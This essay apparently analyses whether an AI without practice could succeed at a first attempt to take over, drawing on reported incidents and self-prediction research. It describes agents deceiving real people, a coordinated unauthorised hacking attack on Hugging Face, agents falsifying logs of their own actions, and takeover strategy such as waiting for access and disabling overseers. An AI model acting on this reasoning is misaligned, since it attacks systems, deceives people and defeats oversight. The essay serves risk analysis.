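Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the simulated network, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agent realised it was dealing with real people, so it may have acted this way partly because it thought everything was part of the simulation.

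This was a composite task with a person on the other side, which makes it more like a takeover than the simulated network was. The agent combined research, programming and deception without being asked to, then failed because one person was careful. A single refusal is weak evidence, especially as AISI thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could keep trying different things against its servers, whereas each new approach to a wary maintainer gives that person another reason to be suspicious.

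### Hundreds of tries at once

The Hugging Face agents succeeded partly because there were so many of them. Suppose that each of 700 agents has only a 1% chance of finding a way past some obstacle. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

An agent that finds a method that works can tell the others. Something like this happened on 11 July, when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and hundreds dropped other work to use it. The agents' chances of success weren't independent, since copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But the attack clearly isn't evidence that a single agent would succeed in a single attempt, because most of the agents didn't have to discover anything.

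The same calculation also works for the defender. If each of the 700 agents has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that people act on, someone will almost certainly learn of the attack. Having many agents helps the attacker when a failed attempt has little consequence, as when Hugging Face's systems turned some agents away as bots and the agents simply looked for ways around this. But it is a liability when one failure can expose the whole group.

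The agents were also unusually well trained in the skills the attack needed. Hacking gives quick feedback, and OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and to work with other agents. No comparable training is known for skills such as winning over an army. The attack shows that agents can use heavily trained skills for a goal nobody assigned, against real systems whose owners hadn't agreed to be tested. This is strong evidence about a plan that depends mostly on hacking, but much weaker evidence about the other parts of a takeover.

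### Attacks that nobody noticed

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. There may have been others that nobody detected, and we can't count them. Because the known cases leave out agents that hide well, they make agents look clumsier than they are. But attempts that fail at once don't usually make the news, so the known cases also look more impressive than a typical attempt.

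We therefore can't calculate a success rate from the known incidents. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log such cases systematically. Such logs would help count the failures, but they would omit any agent that the company never caught.

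Even when an attack is known, investigators may miss some of what the agents did. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All of these were small and obvious tests, but METR says it can't rule out subtler falsification, which would be designed to be harder to find. METR also had too much material to read, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Commenters on LessWrong objected to this. They also objected that OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR had already said in response to the last concern that, apart from the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

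AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 comes closest to a real rate, because AISI reviewed every run, including those that had set off no alarm. But it measures attempts rather than successes, and the runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI is now searching its older tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

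## What the results imply for a first attempt to seize power

The evidence on unpractised tasks suggests a tempting argument:

1. AI models succeed at composite tasks that they never practised.
2. Seizing power is a composite task that no AI has practised.
3. So a lack of practice would not stop an AI from seizing power.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 is true only of some tasks and nothing here shows that seizing power is one of them. Astra proved or disproved two open Erdős conjectures every time it tried, but it failed all 50 of its first attempts to play tic-tac-toe with a robot arm. As far as anyone knows, it had not practised either task.

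The results show that never having practised a task doesn't guarantee failure at it, which is enough to refute the strong version of the no-practice objection as a general rule. Inferring that a first attempt to seize power could succeed also requires the premise that seizing power resembles the tasks at which unpractised models succeed, in the respects that make success possible.

A sceptic can reply that a takeover is an exception to the general rule, but then the sceptic also needs the premise that some particular feature of a takeover makes rehearsal indispensable. It isn't enough that nobody has ever taken over the world, since nobody had solved those Erdős problems either.

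### How the tests compare with the plan

The table compares a plan to seize power with the tasks that models have done without practice. The third column is partly guesswork, since nobody knows what such a plan would contain.

| Feature | Tasks in the tests | A plan to seize power | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | Usually two to six, though AISI's simulated network attack had 32 steps | Probably dozens, including deception, hacking and logistics | Partly: small mixtures, but not this one |
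| Length | Minutes to about a week of human work | Probably months or years of human work | Only at the short end |
| Feedback | Usually quick and reliable, as from a proof checker | Quick for code, but slow and ambiguous for people's reactions | Mostly with good feedback; models did worse without it |
| Chance to retry | Many retries within one attempt | Few once people notice | Hardly at all without retries |
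| Opponents who adapt | Almost never | Governments, companies and perhaps other AIs | Only in a few real incidents |
| Irreversible steps | Rare | Several, including the first open move | Only in small trials with real robots, where such steps caused many failures |

The differences in the first two rows are matters of degree and are shrinking as models improve, but they still matter. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened a set of simulated physical tasks in stages, and the success rate of GPT-5 models fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but their success rates also fall as tasks get longer.

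The last three rows are more serious because there is so little evidence about them. AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program beat opponents who adapted, but only after an enormous amount of practice, so they aren't evidence against the objection.

These features also make each other worse. An attentive opponent can stop the AI from retrying a step that it could otherwise have retried. Slow feedback gives a mistake more time to do damage before the AI notices it. In the training experiments, models that were good at separate skills often failed when they had to combine them. Similarly, an agent that can handle a long task and can handle an opponent may fail when it has to do both at once.

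Researchers could test more of this than they have, for example by putting a live security team on a simulated network, letting the team learn during the attack, and ending the attempt for good once the team catches the agent. A high success rate on the first try would be much better evidence about whether a takeover could succeed than more mathematical proofs.

The comparison assumes one decisive, unrehearsed attempt, so it would not fit a plan made of gradual or repeated steps. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano treats a lone AI scheming against a human world as possible but not the most likely danger.

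### How far the results should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a result should change a belief. Suppose somebody starts out 60% confident in the objection, and thinks that results like the ones so far had a 90% chance of turning up if the objection is false. Let *L* be the chance of the same results if the objection is true. The person's new confidence should be

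(0.6 × *L*) ÷ (0.6 × *L* + 0.4 × 0.9).

The strong version makes the results surprising. If an AI could do nothing difficult without rehearsing it, Astra shouldn't have been able to solve open problems in mathematics, and a robot model shouldn't have been able to play chess with real pieces when it had practised only simpler movements. Suppose *L* is therefore 20%. The new confidence is

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.36) = 25%.

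Somebody who believes only the weak version can comfortably expect models to do well on short, forgiving tasks. If *L* is 70%, the new confidence is

0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.36) = 54%.

The same evidence more than halves confidence in the strong version but barely changes confidence in the weak one, because the results are nearly as likely if the weak version is true as if it is false. The numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between the two versions doesn't depend much on them.

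Repeating this calculation for every new paper would be a mistake, because results from similar tests aren't independent. Ten independent results that each had a 70% chance under the weak version and a 90% chance otherwise would lower confidence in the weak version from 60% to 11%. But if all ten tests allow retries and have no opponent, none of them would reveal whether something about opponents defeats unpractised agents.

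A result that is unlikely if the weak version is true should change confidence in it much more. Suppose agents reliably beat the live security team on the first try, and that this had a 10% chance of happening if the weak version is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Someone who was 54% confident in the weak version should then drop to 19%. A clear failure in the same test would support the objection.

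### Whether an AI could predict its own success

To choose well between attacking and waiting, an AI would have to predict its own performance on a task it had never tried.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this kind of prediction by asking models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately having them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models generally weren't better at this than older and smaller ones. Among the Claude models, though, the more capable ones made better predictions.

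In another experiment, a model received nine job offers, one after another. It earned a dollar if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 accepted too many jobs throughout and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after its early failures, and was soon accepting about half the jobs and making money. Its confidence had fallen only a little, so it had mostly become less willing to take risks.

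The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Barkan and colleagues conclude that this overconfidence limits the current danger from AI systems that act against people's wishes in settings where failure has serious consequences, but warn that models' self-knowledge could improve rapidly.

The problem also appears in longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model to judge the finished work.

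| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini was no more realistic before it started work, when it gave itself a 99% chance of success on average. Asking the other models wouldn't have helped much either. All three models made the same prediction beforehand about success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but these shared predictions were right only 13% of the time. An AI that asked other AIs to check its plan might therefore get a unanimous wrong answer. The models did better when Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for faults instead of asking whether the work was correct, but they were still overconfident.

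Models can also lose confidence without good reason. Three-quarters of the way through a task, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 17% on average, which was too low. Its confidence had fallen slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed. An AI like this might abandon a takeover that was going well.

### Predictions about combinations and long searches

A takeover would require many skills at once, and models seem to be especially poor at predicting how well they will do on tasks that combine skills. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on 112 tasks that each drew on two subjects. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but every model got less than 54% of the tasks right. A model that judges a whole task by how easy each part looks will be overconfident in this way.

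Wang also found that telling models how well they had done in each subject made no significant difference to how often they went ahead in a weak subject and got the answer wrong. An external program that restricted what they could attempt reduced such failures from 60% to 14%. An AI could presumably write such a program for itself, but the program would need a record of how the AI had done at similar tasks, and there is no such record for takeovers. Wang's study is a single-author preprint, and most of the models it tested were old by the time it appeared.

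Models predict their own success better near the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models as they searched the web for answers to obscure questions. They used the AUROC to measure how well the models' confidence separated successes from failures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through the search and 0.85 when the models had finished.

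One reason is that agents often changed direction. For example, one agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% after it found the right man. The early figures were almost useless as predictions because they were about lines of search that the agent later dropped.

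Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. That is sensible for web searches, but an AI can't start again after a failed takeover. It could finish planning before acting, and its confidence might be more reliable in a finished plan than in a partial one. But the plan would still depend on guesses about how people would respond, and the AI wouldn't learn whether these were right until it acted.

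### Whether training can fix this

Developers can train models to predict their own success more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state, at every step of a simulated household task, how likely it was to succeed. Training reduced the average error in its stated confidence from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The trained model could often recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

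The model's self-knowledge weakens the idea that AI systems are bound to misjudge themselves. But the model gained it from the results of 2,880 attempts at tasks of the same kind, and an AI planning a takeover would lack that sort of experience.

It isn't clear that such training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On more distant subjects, it mostly followed how consistent their answers were. A model that always chose the same wrong answer was therefore confident that it was right.

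This kind of mistake is worrying for anyone making an unprecedented plan. An AI might reach the same plan every time it thought the problem through and take this as a sign that the plan was good. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a false belief about how their test worked, and their agreement did not correct it.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a similar limit in models that interpret images. A model trained on its own results learned roughly how good it was overall. But its own results were no more useful than another model's for learning which untried kinds of task would be hard.

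These studies don't settle how much self-knowledge the best current models have, because most of the models tested were well behind Astra and many of the tests forced them to answer without extended reasoning. Still, the weakness hasn't obviously disappeared. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed on an example based on a simple mathematics problem.

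### Why overconfidence isn't reassuring

An AI that overestimates its odds is more likely to fail if it attacks, but it is also more likely to attack. A patient AI that needs a better than 60% chance to justify attacking should wait if its real chance is 22%. It will attack if it thinks its chance is 77%, which was Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of its own success in the programming tests.

The evidence about self-prediction therefore supports one claim in the weak version of the objection, that an early attempt would probably fail, but counts against the other, that an AI would see this and hold back.

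The risk of a premature attempt also grows with the number of AI systems that want power. Suppose there are ten, all of which would do better to wait, and each has an independent 10% chance of overestimating its odds badly enough to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The first attacker is then likely to be an AI that has misjudged its chances, which fits titotal's prediction that early attacks would fail and serve as warnings. But a failed attack could still kill many people, and a 22% chance of permanently losing control of the world is not small.

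### People may also get only one try

Writers on AI risk worry that humanity will get only one try at building superintelligence safely, which they call the first critical try. This worry closely resembles the no-practice objection. If lack of practice is a serious problem for an AI, it should be a serious problem for its developers too.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the first critical try as the point when an AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to take over the world if it tries. From then on, people's safety depends on the AI choosing not to use that ability.

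Carlsmith points out that having only one try isn't always frightening. Somebody who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one try at not being poisoned, but the water is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes get very complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working on similar problems with lower stakes until they have learned enough to be confident. The worry about AI is that experience with weaker systems may not teach people enough about a system that could take over.

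Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates that worry with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992. The engineers understood the physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground, but they lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

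Yudkowsky also warns that being able to retry parts of a project doesn't mean you can retry the whole project. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but if the company runs out of money, its founders don't get to try again. The same is true of an AI that can rewrite its code many times but gets only one chance to disable the people who could switch it off.

A mistake can remove the means of correcting it. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could send it new software from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An AI attempting a takeover would face a similar risk, since a mistake that alerted its developers might lead them to cut off its access to the computers it needed to recover.

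### What the symmetry shows

The comparison mostly shows that both sides should apply the same standard to people and to AI systems. Anyone who thinks developers can learn enough from weaker AIs should accept that an AI might learn enough from ordinary work. Those who expect developers to fail because tests differ from reality should explain why an AI won't fail because training differs from a takeover. A commenter under *Irretrievability* argued that the real dispute is about how much transfers from the safe cases to the dangerous one, which is also the main question about unpractised AI systems.

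Yudkowsky answers that engineers succeed at a first try only when they understand very well what they are building, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space. A superintelligence might understand people much better than people understand it. But this answer is less convincing for the first AI with any serious chance of taking over, because that AI might be only slightly more capable than the systems people had already studied.

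The ability to take over also has no sharp threshold. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that it is a matter of probability, so successive systems may have gradually better odds. The first system to attempt a takeover might not be likely to succeed.

An AI can choose when to act, while people may not know that a critical try has begun. But people can stage fake opportunities to seize power and see what an AI does, so the AI can't be sure that any apparent opportunity is real. If it attacks and fails, its developers can study the attempt and strengthen their defences, but if people fail to stop it, they may not survive to learn from the failure.

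People also have to stop every attempt, so even a small chance that each one succeeds adds up over many attempts, unless people learn from the early attempts faster than later AIs do.

We can't predict which side will win just from the fact that both have only one try. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. French commanders had studied that war carefully and expected the Ardennes forest to slow an invader down. In 1940 the German army came through it faster than the French had planned for, and France fell. The Germans had fought in Poland the year before, but they had never conquered France by that route, so the invasion was the first real test of both their plan and the French defence.

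An AI's first attempt at a takeover would also be the first time anyone had to stop one. OpenAI spent months misreading its own agents' message boards, which suggests that people would be learning too. Those who argue that an AI would need practice usually overlook this and compare an inexperienced AI with a world that already knows how to respond.

### The best reply on each side

A defender of the objection can now drop the claim that AI systems are helpless at anything they haven't rehearsed, and argue instead that rehearsal matters most when feedback is poor, mistakes are permanent and somebody is working against the AI. Researchers have tested these conditions least, and the little evidence there is looks bad for the AI. A single careful maintainer defeated AISI's agent, strong robot models often failed because of one error they couldn't undo, and models regularly mistake failure for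 success.

These results are a good reason to expect a takeover attempt by a current system to fail, but a much weaker reason to expect later systems to fail, because scores are improving quickly. Anyone who used ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to argue that models couldn't cope with unfamiliar games would have had to withdraw the argument by September. Someone who argues that a takeover would need practice has to give some reason to think that opponents and permanent mistakes will remain difficult for AI systems when so many other things have become easier for them.

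The best reply is that an AI doesn't need to practise a takeover if its ordinary work teaches it nearly everything a takeover requires. Alex, the imaginary model in Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, becomes a "generally competent creative planner" in this way. Such a model could choose a plan that relied mostly on its strongest skills, and wait until people gave it access to the systems it needed. The people trying to stop it would have no more experience of a takeover attempt than it did.

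This reply assumes that whatever a takeover requires beyond ordinary work is small or easy. It may be neither, since ordinary work gives an AI little legitimate reason to practise hiding from its developers or outwitting people who already suspect it. But developers can teach such skills without meaning to, as OpenAI did when it rewarded its research model for getting around the limits of a task.
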